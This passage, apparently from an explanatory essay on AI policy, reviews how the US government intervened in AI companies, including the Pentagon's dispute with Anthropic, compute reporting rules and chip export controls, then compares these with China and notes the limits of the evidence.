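American officials have intervened heavily in one company's business without owning any of it. The Atomic Energy Commission told its contractors how to run atomic plants, but it didn't try to stop other firms from trading with a contractor it disliked. Hegseth's first order did try to stop other firms from trading with the company, and Lin struck it down. The surviving part is a much narrower, ordinary exclusion from defence work.

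Governments have had little oversight of computing. Biden's executive order would have required companies to tell the government where the largest clusters were, but it lasted only fifteen months. Chip export controls cover many more machines, but they mostly restrict sales to foreign buyers and don't give officials information about what anyone is computing.

None of these American measures censored research or banned the publication of weights. However, Lin found that the government had punished a company for speaking, which might make other executives more careful about what they say. China has gone much further than Cold War America in controlling what information its citizens can get from software, but its aim has been to protect the government's political position.

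The evidence here covers about three years, and most of it comes from one country and much of it from one administration. The Pentagon case is well documented because Anthropic sued, while most companies would rather settle a disagreement quietly. Google and OpenAI also supply AI to the military, but outsiders know far less about the terms they agreed to. Any secret arrangements between officials and AI companies, like those with the telegraph companies after 1945, wouldn't appear in a court record.

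No government has yet had to respond to a disaster that AI clearly caused. The officials of 2026 were dealing with a contract dispute, some embarrassing intrusions and a model that its maker had held back. They might use their powers very differently after an attack that killed thousands of people.
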